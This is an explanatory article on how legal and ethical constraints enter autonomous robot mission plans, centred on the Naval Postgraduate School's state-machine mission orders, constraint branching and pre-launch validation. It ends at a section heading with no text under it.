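# Run-Time Ethical Constraints in Robot Mission Planning

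## What is a mission plan, and where can an ethical check enter it?

Run-time ethical constraints are legal, safety or moral conditions that an autonomous robot checks while it carries out a mission, such as staying at least 50 metres from any diver or keeping out of the marine reserve. The conditions come from law and ethics, and robotics provides the methods for writing them into a plan and monitoring them. Researchers have designed these checks for submarines, aircraft, weapons and care robots.

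The question arose for vehicles that work out of contact with people. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so an operator ashore usually cannot stop a submerged robot about to do something wrong. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), Brutzman, Davis and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School set out to put ethical limits on vehicles that run "with only occasional human control".

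Take a small survey robot that maps the seabed of a bay where people dive. Its operator wants a complete map and wants the robot to stay at least 50 metres from every diver.

### From the mission down to the rudder

The mission is the whole job, such as mapping the bay and coming back. Mission orders set out that job as goals, with rules for moving from one goal to the next. A goal is a step that ends in an outcome the robot can report, such as "survey finished" or "battery too low to finish". Each goal breaks down into tasks, and each task into actions. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, give the example of a delivery robot whose goal is to take a package to room 221. Its tasks include following the corridor and opening the door, and its actions include raising an arm to the doorknob. For the survey robot, surveying the bay is a goal, diving to ten metres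 and following lane 3 are tasks, and small movements of the rudder and propeller are actions. Brutzman and colleagues often write "task" where others write "goal".

A planner is a program that chooses actions and arranges them in a sequence, called a plan. A controller turns the current action into motor commands and corrects errors caused by waves and currents. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Nau, 2025) describes planning as deciding what to do and acting as deciding how to do it.

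The program needs a model of each action that lists the action's preconditions (what must be true before it can start) and effects (what will be true afterwards). In symbols, s′ = γ(s, a) means that performing action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, "follow lane 3" might have the precondition "at the start of lane 3, with at least 20% battery" and the effect "lane 3 is on the map". The planner searches for a sequence of actions whose combined effects achieve the goal.

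The state s in that formula is a simplified description of the world. Wertheim and Brafman (2025), in *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*, describe a planner that uses the single word "kitchen" while the navigation software needs coordinates. An ethical rule about divers therefore cannot affect the plan unless someone has put divers into the model.

The plan may also change during the mission. Robots rarely work in environments predictable enough to plan everything in advance, so many systems update their model of the world after each action and replan if something unexpected has happened. Replanning keeps the computation simple because the planner can treat its current model as true. Wertheim and Brafman point out that such a planner therefore has no reason to seek information. If its model assumes the bay is empty, for example, it will not send the robot to look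 for divers.

Most robot software divides this work among three layers, which Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, describe as the dominant design. The deliberative layer on top holds the mission and the plan. The middle layer runs behaviours, such as following a lane at constant depth. The control layer at the bottom adjusts rudder and propeller many times a second. In the LAAS architecture, an influential 1998 version described in *ROSA* (2025), the top layer contains a planner and a supervisor that monitors the plan's progress and triggers replanning. The Naval Postgraduate School's three-layer design, the Rational Behavior Model, copies a ship's chain of command.

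Robot control software is split into layers, rather than written as one program, mostly because of speed. A planner that occasionally takes two seconds may be too slow for collision avoidance, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) observes. Motor control also cannot wait for reasoning about the mission. The lower layers therefore react on their own and report upward on feasibility, progress and exceptions. An ethical check in the top layer depends entirely on those reports. If the sonar software never reports a diver ahead, the robot won't apply a rule about divers in its mission orders.

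### Missions as finite state machines

Many designers write the top layer as a finite state machine, which has a finite list of states, exactly one of which is current, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the latest report. The survey mission needs three states.

| Current state | Report | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | survey finished | Return |
| Survey | battery low | Return |
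| Return | at the pick-up point | Surface |

The mission ends at Surface, the final state. The same reports always lead to the same states, so an operator can trace every possible course of the mission on paper, in this case two. The operator will also find that no row covers a robot that cannot reach the pick-up point. Brutzman and colleagues chose state machines for naval missions largely because this predictability lets people test the orders before the vehicle sails.

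State machines become less convenient as missions grow, because each new recovery case adds transitions and a large machine without internal structure is hard to inspect. *Physical AI* compares the state machine with a common alternative, the behaviour tree, in which every node returns success, failure or "running" to the node above it and the software repeatedly re-evaluates the tree. Designers can reuse a branch of such a tree in other missions. State machines remain the better choice for a small number of modes with well-defined transitions, and they suit formal proof. The standard example in the naval work, a search-and-sample mission with five phases, easily fits that description.

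### Design time, launch and run time

Engineers can check a robot at design time, before anyone has a particular mission in mind. For the survey robot, they might prove that it can always stop within eight metres. Before launch, operators can check the orders for a particular mission, and might compare the survey lanes with the local dive club's bookings. At run time, while the mission is under way, the robot itself can check conditions, and it has to use its sonar to detect any diver who did not book.

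*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) argues for adding checks during execution because systems that engineers have proved correct can still fail when the environment departs from the design assumptions. These checks give a weaker guarantee than model checking, the usual design-time method, which explores every state that a model of the system can reach. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes run-time verification as a lightweight complement that analyses the execution actually taking place. It can detect a breach when one occurs, but it cannot show that none will occur later.

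*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which run-time monitoring handles complex systems better but provides weaker guarantees. In the simplest arrangement, the monitor halts the robot when it detects an error so that a person can step in. This is reasonable in a laboratory, but a robot halted at the bottom of a bay may wait a long time for someone to intervene.

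### Prohibitions, permissions and preconditions

The vocabulary of rules for robots comes from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out a traditional scheme that defines the other terms from obligation. If OB p means "it is obligatory that p", then p is impermissible, or prohibited, when its opposite is obligatory (OB ¬p), and permissible when its opposite is not obligatory (¬OB ¬p). A prohibition on passing within 50 metres of a diver is therefore an obligation not to do so. If the orders contain all the robot's obligations, anything they don't prohibit is permitted, so a robot with no rule about the reef may cross it.

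Agents can break obligations but not laws of nature, so "it is obligatory that p" does not imply p. A rule in a robot's orders therefore needs some mechanism to detect or prevent a breach. The traditional scheme also assumes that obligations never conflict, a principle the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as open to challenge. Orders could conflict at sea if, for example, a robot's hull floods near divers and it has one order to surface at once and another not to rise near divers.

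In a planner's model, an action's ordinary preconditions determine whether it can work, not whether the robot is permitted to perform it. "Follow lane 3" can meet all of them while a diver is in the middle of the lane. Designers can write a prohibition as an extra precondition, such as "no diver within 50 metres of lane 3". Brutzman and colleagues treat ethical constraints this way and add that the condition must keep holding while the robot works, which is essential because a diver can approach the lane after the robot starts.

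A safety limit bounds something physical, such as distance, speed or depth, to prevent injury or damage. An ethical constraint can also rest on law or morality, and it can forbid an act that would injure nobody. Brutzman and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle trailing an enemy submarine when the submarine enters a prohibited marine preserve. The vehicle needs to abort or ask its commanders before it follows, even though the water inside the preserve may be no more dangerous than the water outside.

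Collision checks miss cases like this because a robot can pass all of them and still be somewhere it has no right to be. Most run-time safety filters for vehicles deal with collisions and road boundaries, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which adds checks on restricted regions and on the budget left for the mission.

Safety limits and ethical constraints still overlap a lot. The 50-metre rule is both. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) discusses a decision system for unmanned aircraft whose ethical features include "do not collide with people", although that rule is plainly about safety. Vanderelst and Winfield call safety essential but not sufficient, which seems right. The naval work also uses "ethics" more narrowly than a philosopher would expect. In *Ethical Mission Definition and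 Execution for Maritime Robotic Vehicles* (Davis, Brutzman and colleagues, 2016), the word refers chiefly to the law of armed conflict and rules of engagement, which are military orders on when and how forces may use force.

### Four places for the check

Suppose the robot is following lane 3 when its sonar detects a diver 80 metres ahead. The 50-metre rule could take effect at four places in the software.

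The operator can write the rule into the mission orders, as a condition on the goal of surveying the bay. This adds one row to the state machine above, which moves the robot from Survey to Return on the report "diver closer than 60 metres". The extra ten metres leave room to stop. Anyone who can read the orders can read the rule and work out before launch what the robot will do. But the rule can only switch between whole goals, not adjust how the robot carries one out, so the robot returns with half a map when a short detour might have been enough.

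A filter leaves the orders unchanged and checks each command before it reaches the motors. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) defines it as a system that monitors the command and changes it only when safety requires. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes two common ways of intervening. The filter can switch to a backup controller that engineers have already verified, or it can compute a modified command that keeps the vehicle safe. Neither method depends on where the original command came from, so a filter can check commands from a human pilot or from an AI controller too complex to verify at design time.

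In the bay, the filter lets the robot continue for about twenty metres and then replaces "ahead" with "stop". An ethical governor is a module of this kind that applies legal or moral rules. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes governors that approve or refuse a whole plan, but a filter on single commands doesn't take the rest of the mission into account. It can keep the robot away from the diver, but it can't find another way to finish lane 3.

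The rule can also operate in the planner, which can look for another way to do the survey. The planner might produce three plans: finish lane 3 and pass 30 metres from the diver, survey the other lanes first and come back, or skip lane 3 altogether. In ETHAN, the aircraft system that Dennis and Fisher discuss, the planner labels each candidate plan with the principles it would break, and a separate reasoning program ranks the plans by an ethical policy. For the survey robot, a sensible policy would rank "come back later" first, and the operator would probably get the whole map. This only works if the planner can predict the breach, so its model must include divers and some estimate of where they will be.

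A language model used as a planner needs a guardrail, a fixed program that checks the model's proposals before the robot acts on them. Given the instruction "map the bay but mind the divers", the model may produce a sensible plan, but it may also include a step the robot cannot perform or a route straight through the dive site. In the design of Liu and colleagues, the language model proposes steps but cannot move the robots; only a deterministic program can do that. Just before each step, the program checks that the robot has the required skill, that the details match the request, that the step comes next in the agreed sequence, that its preconditions hold, and that any information it needs from earlier steps has arrived.

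Liu and colleagues also tested the model without the checker, giving it better information about the robots and the rules instead. More than 20% of its commands were still invalid, compared with 0% when the checker was used. These checks mostly cover whether a step is possible and in the right order, not whether it is ethical. However, a condition such as "no diver within 50 metres" could be added to the preconditions without changing the design.

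A designer can put checks in several of these places in the same robot, but they will all fail if the sonar misses the diver. Brutzman and colleagues put the check in the mission orders. They hold that ethical tasking only modifies ordinary tasking. This view conflicts with projects that try to give machines their own moral reasoning.

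## How are ethical constraints written into a robot's mission orders?

The Naval Postgraduate School method starts from orders that a human crew could carry out. An operator writes the mission as a short list of goals in plain English, decides which goal follows each success or failure, and gives each goal conditions that must hold while the robot works on it. Before anyone translates the orders into a form that the vehicle can run, a person rehearses them by answering in the robot's place.

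### A submarine's chain of command in software

The orders run on the three-level Rational Behavior Model (RBM), which comes from Byrnes's doctoral dissertation at the school, *The Rational Behavior Model* (1993). Brutzman and colleagues match each level to part of a submarine's crew. The strategic level, like the commanding officer, selects the next goal. The tactical level, like the officers on watch led by the officer of the deck, turns that goal into behaviours such as planning a search, following waypoints and avoiding obstacles by sonar. The execution level, like the enlisted crew, operates the rudders, diving planes and engines.

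The strategic level has no map or clock and does no arithmetic. It issues one command, such as "search area A", and waits. When the tactical level reports how the goal ended, the strategic level looks up the next goal and issues the next command. McGhee, Brutzman and Davis (2011), in *A Universal Multiphase Mission Execution Automaton (MEA) with Prolog Implementation*, compare this level to a submarine commander carrying out formal written orders. The comparison is imperfect because a real commander can also observe the surroundings directly.

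The tactical level keeps the robot's model of its surroundings, so it has to estimate the distance to a ship ahead, compare it with the limit in the orders and send the strategic level a single word. The strategic level receives only that word, with no description of the ship. The designers allowed only two or three possible words so that there would be few enough cases for a person to test.

### The search-and-sample mission

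For years, the group has used the same example, in which an underwater vehicle searches two areas, takes an environmental sample from one, meets a second vehicle and goes home.

| Goal | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
| 2. Take a sample in area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Search area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Meet the second vehicle in area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
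| 5. Return to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

Orders for a human crew could leave out the last column, because a crew whose search fails can radio for guidance or use their judgement. A submerged robot can do neither, so the operator has to decide in advance what it should do after each failure. Some of these decisions are debatable. For example, a robot that cannot get its sample goes home without searching area B, and the orders don't include a reason. But anyone who disagrees can find the entry in the table and change it.

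The group makes the orders machine-readable by writing them in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), which Duane Davis developed in a 2006 dissertation. AVCL uses XML, a text format that labels each piece of data. In a simplified version that Brutzman and colleagues printed in 2013, each goal has a type, an area and two further labels, "nextOnSucceed" and "nextOnFail", which hold the entries from the two right-hand columns of the table. The language has twelve types of goal, including search, patrol, rendezvous, jam, attack and demolish. A separate set of commands for the lower levels copies orders given on a ship's bridge, such as "all ahead full".

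An AVCL goal specifies what the robot must achieve but not how. For example, one version of goal 1 specifies a rectangle 500 metres by 3,000 metres and an 80% chance of detecting what is there, and the tactical level works out the search pattern. The same orders can therefore serve different vehicles, provided each has software that can carry out the goal and report the result.

### Six constraints on the mission

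The goals alone would let the robot cross a busy shipping lane just below the surface while searching all of area A, so the naval researchers attach constraints to the goals. In 2016, Davis and colleagues specified which goals each constraint covers.

| Constraint | Goals covered |
|---|---|
| 1. Navigation stays accurate within acceptable limits | All |
| 2. All safety equipment works | All |
| 3. All mission systems work | 1 to 3 |
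| 4. The vehicle stays 1,000 m to the side of shipping lanes, or at least 20 m deep | 1 to 4 |
| 5. The vehicle can detect surface contacts, such as ships, within 5,000 m | All |
| 6. The vehicle keeps at least 1,000 m from every surface contact it detects | 1 to 4 |

Most of these constraints resemble a checklist for good seamanship, because the group wants robots to observe the limits that crews already observe. The 2016 list has a seventh constraint, which keeps the vehicle at least 20 metres deep during goal 5, the trip home. Constraints 4 and 6 do not cover that trip, so the depth requirement presumably protects any ships that the robot passes on the way.

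Constraints 5 and 6 are both necessary. Constraint 6 covers only contacts that the vehicle detects, so a robot with a dead sonar would satisfy it even if it hit a ship. Constraint 5 therefore makes the ability to detect ships a condition of continuing the mission. Any rule about keeping away from something needs a similar companion rule that requires the robot to be able to detect it.

Whether 5,000 metres is far enough depends on speed. If a ship heads straight for the robot from that distance and holds its course, the robot can stay 1,000 metres away only if it moves at least a fifth as fast as the ship, even if it turns at once in the best direction. Against a ship doing twenty knots, the robot needs to do four. Diving does not obviously help, because constraint 6, unlike constraint 4, has no exception for depth. A slower robot will therefore sometimes be unable to obey the constraint.

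Brutzman and colleagues require every constraint to have a true-or-false answer that a human supervisor, a simulation or the robot's own sensors can determine. Constraint 6 easily meets this requirement, but Constraint 1 does not yet, because "acceptable limits" is not a number. Somebody has to supply one before launch. If a goal has several constraints, the software combines them into one overall result.

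The requirement also limits which rules the method could handle in practice. Davis and colleagues listed what AVCL could express and what the group's simulator could test in 2016. Both could handle areas to avoid, depth zones, time windows and navigation accuracy. Neither could yet handle the maritime rules of the road, which according to the slides need a rule-based path planner and a model of the robot's sensing. Neither could handle deciding whether a contact has hostile intent or choosing a proportionate weapons response. So the method worked best for limits that can be checked by measuring position, depth or time, and it could not yet handle most of the rules that most people would call ethical.

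### From two outcomes to three

Mission orders must also specify what happens when a constraint is violated. In 2013 Brutzman and colleagues chose the simplest option and counted every violation as a failure of the goal. If a ship came too close during the search of area A, the tactical level would report failure and the robot would go on to area B, as if it had searched area A and found nothing. This approach required no changes to the existing control software.

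Constraints are supposed to hold before a goal and throughout it, but the 2013 test program checked them only once per task. Before each task began, it prompted the person running the test to say whether ethical execution was possible, so the test could not account for a ship that appeared halfway through a search.

The printed example also contains a mismatch between the written rule and the program. The rule sends the robot to goal 4, the rendezvous, if it cannot search area A ethically. In the test run below the rule, the person answers that an ethical search is impossible, but the program moves on to goal 3, area B. This happened even though the orders were very short, in plain English, and written by people who had worked on them for years. This is a good reason to run every case before launch, but only if somebody compares each run with what the orders were meant to do.

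The same paper suggested a third outcome to separate ethical failures from ordinary ones. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2018) then built their missions on it in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision*. Each goal ends in success, failure or the imminent violation of a constraint, and the operator chooses a next step for each outcome. The tactical level has to report an imminent violation while the robot can still stop in time to prevent it.

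With three outcomes, the robot can react differently to an empty search area than to a ship in the way. In the search-and-sample mission, the robot still goes to area B after a failed search of area A, but goes straight to the rendezvous in area C if a violation is imminent. An operator might want this if areas A and B lie along the same shipping route, because a ship in one could soon be in the other. The third outcome also lets an investigator tell from the log whether the robot found nothing or stopped to avoid breaking a rule. In a mission with only two outcomes, both would be logged as "failed".

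Any mission written with three-way branching could also be written with two-way branching. The operator would have to add a step after each failure to check whether a constraint caused it. A mission with five goals would need up to five extra steps, and it would be easy to leave one out. The third outcome therefore mostly helps the people who write and check the orders. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) fairly describes the benefit as simpler and clearer mission logic "without loss of generality".

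The third outcome has since become broader. The group now calls it an exception, and in *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019), low fuel and faulty hardware can trigger it as well as ethical constraints. This is convenient for programmers, who use the same word for unexpected events in ordinary software. But it also makes the third outcome less informative, because an exception in a log no longer necessarily means that the robot was about to break a rule.

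The diagrams also introduce default rules for branches that the operator leaves blank. If a goal has no failure branch, failure leads wherever success leads. If a goal has no exception branch, the robot uses the mission's general exception branch, or the goal's failure branch if there is no general one. Under these rules, if a mission has no general exception branch and a goal has only a success branch, the robot would respond to an imminent violation exactly as it would to a success. The published missions avoid this because they have a general exception branch. Still, it would be safer to reject orders with a missing branch than to fill it in, particularly since the three outcomes were meant to make the operator think about each one.

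### The mission execution automaton

The group calls the machine that steps through the orders a mission execution automaton (MEA). Formally, it has eight parts:

M = (Q, Γᵢ, Γᵣ, b, δ, γ, q₀, F)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the search-and-sample mission |
|---|---|---|
| Q | The finite set of states | The five goals, "complete" and "aborted" |
| Γᵢ | The commands that the machine can send to the tactical level | "Search area A", "return to base" and so on |
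| Γᵣ | The finite set of responses that can come back | Succeed, fail, constraint |
| b | A blank command in Γᵢ, which sends nothing, so the machine stops | The command in a final state |
| δ | The function from a state and a response to the next state | δ(goal 1, fail) = goal 3 |
| γ | The function from a state to the command for that state | γ(goal 3) = "search area B" |
| q₀ | The starting state | Goal 1 |
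| F | The final states | "Complete" and "aborted" |

The table of goals earlier in this section is the function δ: (Q \ F) × Γᵣ → Q written out, where Q \ F is the set of all states except the final ones. No state follows a final state, so the mission ends there.

Constraints require adding a set C, which contains all the constraints in the orders, and a function τ, which assigns to each state the constraints that apply in it. For example, τ(goal 4) = {1, 2, 4, 5, 6} and τ(goal 5) = {1, 2, 5}. The command function γ then changes so that each command is sent to the tactical level with its constraints. The robot receives "return to base, subject to constraints 1, 2 and 5" instead of "return to base".

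The MEA is a generalisation of the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine is a finite state machine that reads and writes an endless tape. Brutzman and colleagues replace the tape with any outside agent that accepts commands and gives answers from a fixed list. The agent can be a robot or a person at a keyboard, and the MEA behaves identically in both cases. A rehearsal with a person therefore tests the actual mission logic.

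The group also separates the orders from the program that runs them, a fixed "mission execution engine" that can run any orders in the right format. Written in the logic programming language Prolog, the engine is 14 lines long and the search-and-sample orders are 28. A careful reader can check all 42 lines in an afternoon, which is unusual for software that controls a vehicle.

In one published test run, the engine begins with "search area A" and the person answers "constraint". Since δ(goal 1, constraint) = goal 4, the engine orders the rendezvous in area C. The person answers "constraint" again, and the engine moves to goal 5 and orders the robot back to base. After a third "constraint", the engine aborts the mission.

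A single broken sonar could cause three violations in a row on a real mission. Constraint 5 covers the whole mission, so if the robot can no longer detect ships at 5,000 metres, it cannot continue the search, go to the rendezvous or return to base. The machine would run through its remaining goals in moments and abort the mission wherever the robot was.

That result may be right near a shipping lane but wrong in an empty bay. The strategic level receives the same word, "constraint", for a passing ship and for a failed sonar. The ship will probably be gone in ten minutes, while the sonar will stay broken until somebody repairs the vehicle, yet each goal has only one branch for both. An operator can work around this by leaving constraint 5 off the return trip, or by replacing it there with a minimum depth, but has to spot the problem first. The run with three constraints in a row is the sort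 of test that reveals it.

Specifying what "aborted" means in practice also helps. Later diagrams by Brutzman and McGhee replace the word with instructions. A robot whose mission ends in failure halts and deploys a recovery beacon, while one whose mission ends in an unplanned exception halts and awaits further orders.

### How many ways can the mission go?

Counting backwards from the last goal is an easy way to check the claim that a person can test every case. With two-way branching, goal 5 can end in two ways. Goal 4 can also end in two ways, and both lead to goal 5, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible sequences of outcomes from goal 4 onwards. Each goal's count in the table is the sum over its outcomes, where an outcome adds the count of the goal it leads to, or one if it ends the mission.

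| Starting from | Two-way branching | Three-way branching |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Goal 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |
| Goal 3 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 9 + 9 + 3 = 21 |
| Goal 2 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 21 + 3 + 3 = 27 |
| Goal 1 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 27 + 21 + 9 = 57 |

The whole mission therefore has 18 possible sequences of outcomes with two-way branching and 57 with three-way branching. The figure of 57 assumes that a violation leads from goal 1 to goal 4, from goals 2, 3 and 4 to goal 5, and from goal 5 to an abort. The published test runs confirm the branches from goals 1, 4 and 5, but those from goals 2 and 3 are a guess. If a violation during the search of area B led to the rendezvous instead of straight home, there would be 69 sequences.

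Either number is manageable, since a person could work through 57 rehearsals in about two hours at two minutes each. Many sequences visit the same goals in the same order, so there are only three routes through the goals with two-way branching and six with the assumed three-way branches. An operator who reviews these six has seen every route the orders allow, but not every reason the robot might take it.

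The 57 rehearsals show what the robot will do after the tactical level reports "constraint", but not whether that level will send the report when a ship is 1,100 metres away and getting closer.

### Why the strategic level has no loops

The possible sequences can be counted only because the mission never returns to a goal it has left. If a failed search of area A sent the robot back to search it again, the robot could fail any number of times before moving on, and there would be infinitely many possible sequences. Nobody could test them all or guarantee that the mission would finish before the battery ran out.

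The group's original rules for the strategic level therefore ban loops, goals that the robot can never reach, and goals that it can never leave, apart from the final states. A logical check can find many such mistakes before launch.

Real searches use many loops, however, so the ban cannot extend to the tactical level. Depth-first search, a standard method for searching an area with unmapped obstacles, divides the area into cells. The robot moves into a free cell, looks for its target, then moves on to an unvisited neighbouring cell. When there is none, it backs up, marks the cell it has just left as blocked and tries another direction. The program repeats these steps many times and has to store every cell it has marked. In a finite area the search will end, but nobody can test it on every possible arrangement of obstacles.

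The solution is to give each goal a time limit. If the tactical level has not finished a goal by its deadline, it reports failure, and the robot takes the next step that the orders already specify for failure. A bug that makes the robot circle forever is therefore handled like any other failed search. The time limits also restrict how long the mission can last. No route in the example has more than five goals, so if each goal has a two-hour limit, the robot will finish or abort within ten hours.

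Time limits catch a tactical-level search that never ends, but not one that ends promptly with the wrong answer, such as when the software reports success after covering half the area or misses a ship. The group's advice to keep artificial intelligence out of the strategic level but allow it for individual tactical behaviours has the same weakness. A learned search behaviour that is slow will run into the time limit, but one that misjudges distances may break constraint 6 without anybody noticing.

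By 2020 the ban on loops had softened. While designing a mission to protect a merchant ship from pirates, Brutzman and colleagues concluded that the decision logic needed loops, with human checkpoints to keep the robot from getting stuck. A robot that shadows a ship for days has to keep repeating the same few steps. Every loop now needs a condition that ends it, such as a maximum number of repeats, a deadline, low power or an order from a person. Brutzman and McGhee call these loops "algorithm restart, not unbounded looping".

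A limited loop still leaves a finite number of cases, but the number climbs quickly. If a failed search of area B can send the robot back to goal 1 once, the 57 sequences become 153. If it can do so ten times, there are 98,265. A person can't rehearse that many, but a computer can easily run through them. In December 2020 Jon Cefalu demonstrated a Python version of the engine that automatically tests all variations of a mission and detects loops, according to the project's Naval Postgraduate School website, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*. Automatic testing is a reasonable replacement, but it changes the original argument, because the operator who accepts responsibility for the orders no longer sees every case and has to trust a program's summary of them.

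### What ran at sea and what ran on a screen

The school's robots went to sea long before they had ethical constraints. Phoenix, an underwater vehicle about 1.8 metres long, made its first sea tests in the mid-1990s. Its strategic level used rules and facts written in Prolog to work out how to complete the mission. The missions in the water succeeded, but the researchers could not prove in advance that a given set of rules would produce the mission they intended.

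This experience pushed them towards finite state machines. In the early 2000s, Phoenix's successor Aries, which was about 2.4 metres long, ran missions in Monterey Bay with separate branches for success and failure. Brutzman and colleagues report that the team could check these missions by going through all possible outcomes. They also state that neither vehicle had run-time ethical constraints. The researchers began to see a need for these only in the early 2010s, when they considered experiments with larger and more powerful robots. The sea trials therefore support the three-level architecture and, for Aries, two-way branching, but they provide no evidence about the constraints.

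In computer tests of missions with constraints, sometimes a person typed the answers and sometimes a simulated vehicle supplied them. A team also rebuilt the search-and-sample mission in a combat simulation that the US Army and Marine Corps use for analysis, and got corresponding results. Agreement between separate programs is good evidence that the mission logic is clear enough for different programmers to implement, but it provides little evidence of how the missions would work at sea.

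The group's own simulator, the AUV Workbench, adds some physical realism by modeling how a vehicle moves through water. In slides from 2016, Davis and colleagues showed it running the search-and-sample mission. The simulated robot searched area A, took its sample and searched area B, but it could not meet the second vehicle because the simulator did not support a rendezvous. It then went home, as the orders require when a rendezvous fails. This accidentally demonstrated a failure branch, but the slides still list "Add constraints to AVCL and AUV Workbench" as future work.

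By 2020 the group had a new working version of the language, AVCL 3.0, for missions with several participants. It had also moved on to four naval scenarios, the simplest of which is recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard. Brutzman and colleagues describe running an eight-phase version of that mission with a person supplying the answers.

Work has continued since then, mostly on software and data. In the December 2020 demonstration, Cefalu also connected the pirate mission to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on the language model GPT-3, and used the game's replies as simulated events at sea. The Naval Postgraduate School describes some of these replies as outlandish, but the experiment is a legitimate use of the MEA, because any outside agent that can respond to the MEA can be used with it. The website also lists a 2021 project on collecting and reusing data from uncrewed vehicles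 and several papers for a symposium in March 2022.

Field tests of the constraints are still only planned. A September 2020 briefing on the website lists large-scale testing in realistic simulations as a next step, followed by field experiments and exercises on naval ranges. The site lists no sea trial of a mission with ethical constraints. In the tests the group has described, the answer "constraint" came from a person or a simulation, not from a vehicle's own sonar.

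## What can be proved about the orders before launch?

Three kinds of checks are possible before launch. A person can walk through every branch of the mission orders. A reasoning program can test whether the orders are well formed and suit the vehicle. A model checker can test the decision software in every situation its model contains.

| Method | What it proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
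| Exhaustive walk-through | Which goal follows each possible sequence of reports | The robot's reports are true, and a person notices when a sequence is wrong |
| Logical validation | The orders obey the rules for missions and match the vehicle's listed abilities | The list of abilities is accurate |
| Model checking | The software has a stated property in every run of the model | The model resembles the real surroundings, and the property expresses what the designers meant |

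### Walking through every branch

A walk-through proves only which goal the orders select after each report. Brutzman and colleagues nevertheless describe the walk-through of the Aries missions as a proof of correctness, by which they mean that each mission accomplished what the team intended.

The search-and-sample mission had 57 possible sequences of outcomes, but a tester needs far fewer runs to check the program. Each of the five goals has three possible reports, so if the engine handles those 15 cases correctly, it follows the orders in every sequence. The longer rehearsals let a person see where combinations of entries lead, such as the three violations in a row that end in an abort.

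This difference grows with the number of goals. If a mission has ten goals with three possible outcomes each, and every outcome leads to the next goal, a tester can check the program with 30 cases, but a person has 59,049 sequences of outcomes to consider.

### Matching the mission to the vehicle

A walk-through won't reveal that the vehicle has no sonar, so the naval group wrote the Mission Execution Ontology (MEO), a set of logical definitions for missions and the vehicles that carry them out. It uses the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard format for describing things and their relations so that a program can draw conclusions from the descriptions.

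The main classes in the MEO are Mission, Goal, Constraint and Vehicle. VehicleFeature covers equipment such as a sonar, GoalRequirement covers what a goal needs, and EndCondition contains the outcomes succeed, fail and violate. The group lists 28 rules about these classes. For example, a mission must start with exactly one goal, and a constraint on a mission applies to all its goals.

Two rules decide whether vehicle V may take mission M. In ordinary logical notation, where ∀ means "for every" and → means "only if", they are:

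performableBy(M, V) → ∀G (includes(M, G) → hasCapability(V, G))

performableBy(M, V) → ∀C (hasConstraint(M, C) → canIdentify(V, C))

The vehicle must be able to perform every goal G and detect when it is about to violate any constraint C. Under a further rule, a vehicle can identify a constraint if it has a feature that can test that constraint.

Suppose an operator wants to survey the bay with a vehicle that has a navigation system, a depth gauge and an echo sounder that points straight down. The vehicle can follow the lanes, map the seabed and return, so it passes the first rule. The mission also has the constraint "no diver within 50 metres". None of the three instruments can detect a diver ahead, so the vehicle cannot identify that constraint, and the second rule excludes it. The operator has to fit a forward-looking sonar or choose another vehicle.

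In the example, the operator attached the diver rule to the whole mission. If the rule were attached only to the survey goal, the reasoner would miss it unless the ontology also had a rule that passes constraints up from goals to missions. The naval researchers describe this second rule as a possible addition.

To check a mission, Brutzman and colleagues convert the AVCL orders into three-part statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. They load these statements into Protégé, an ontology editor that can test them for contradictions. They then query the data in SPARQL and run the mission in a simulator.

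### Where OWL gets in the way

The rejection in the bay is harder to get than it looks because OWL uses the open-world assumption, which treats a missing statement as unknown, not false. If nobody has listed a forward-looking sonar, the reasoner cannot conclude that the vehicle lacks one. To get a rejection, somebody has to state that the vehicle cannot detect divers or that its list of features is complete.

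The group also had trouble writing an OWL rule that approves a vehicle because it can identify every constraint of a mission. It is easy to write the converse, which says that a vehicle that can perform a mission can identify each of its constraints. But this version is risky, because if an operator mistakenly enters that a vehicle can perform the survey, the reasoner infers that the vehicle can detect divers. It reports a contradiction only if somebody has also entered that the vehicle cannot. The researchers suggest instead ruling out a vehicle if there is any constraint it cannot identify, but they describe the implementation as ongoing work.

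SPARQL gets around both problems in practice because a query searches only the statements on file. It can list every constraint that has no matching sensor in the file, and the operator can treat any result as a rejection.

The ban on loops was also difficult to express in OWL 2. The MEO needs the relation "follows" to be transitive, so that if goal 2 follows goal 1 and goal 3 follows goal 2, goal 3 also follows goal 1. The ban then amounts to a rule that no goal follows itself. But OWL 2 does not allow this rule for a transitive relation, a restriction that helps to guarantee that the reasoner always finishes. The group could only forbid a goal from being its own immediate successor. It left longer loops to ordinary software running beside the reasoner, a sensible choice because a few lines of code can find a loop in a small graph. The later pirate mission, which has limited loops, would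 break the rule as written.

A mission can pass all 28 rules and still be bad. The rules allow a mission to have no constraints. They also limit each outcome to at most one next goal but don't require one, so a goal with no branch for constraint violations passes too. The MEO can confirm that a vehicle is able to follow the limits in its orders, but people still have to include the right limits.

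### How model checking works

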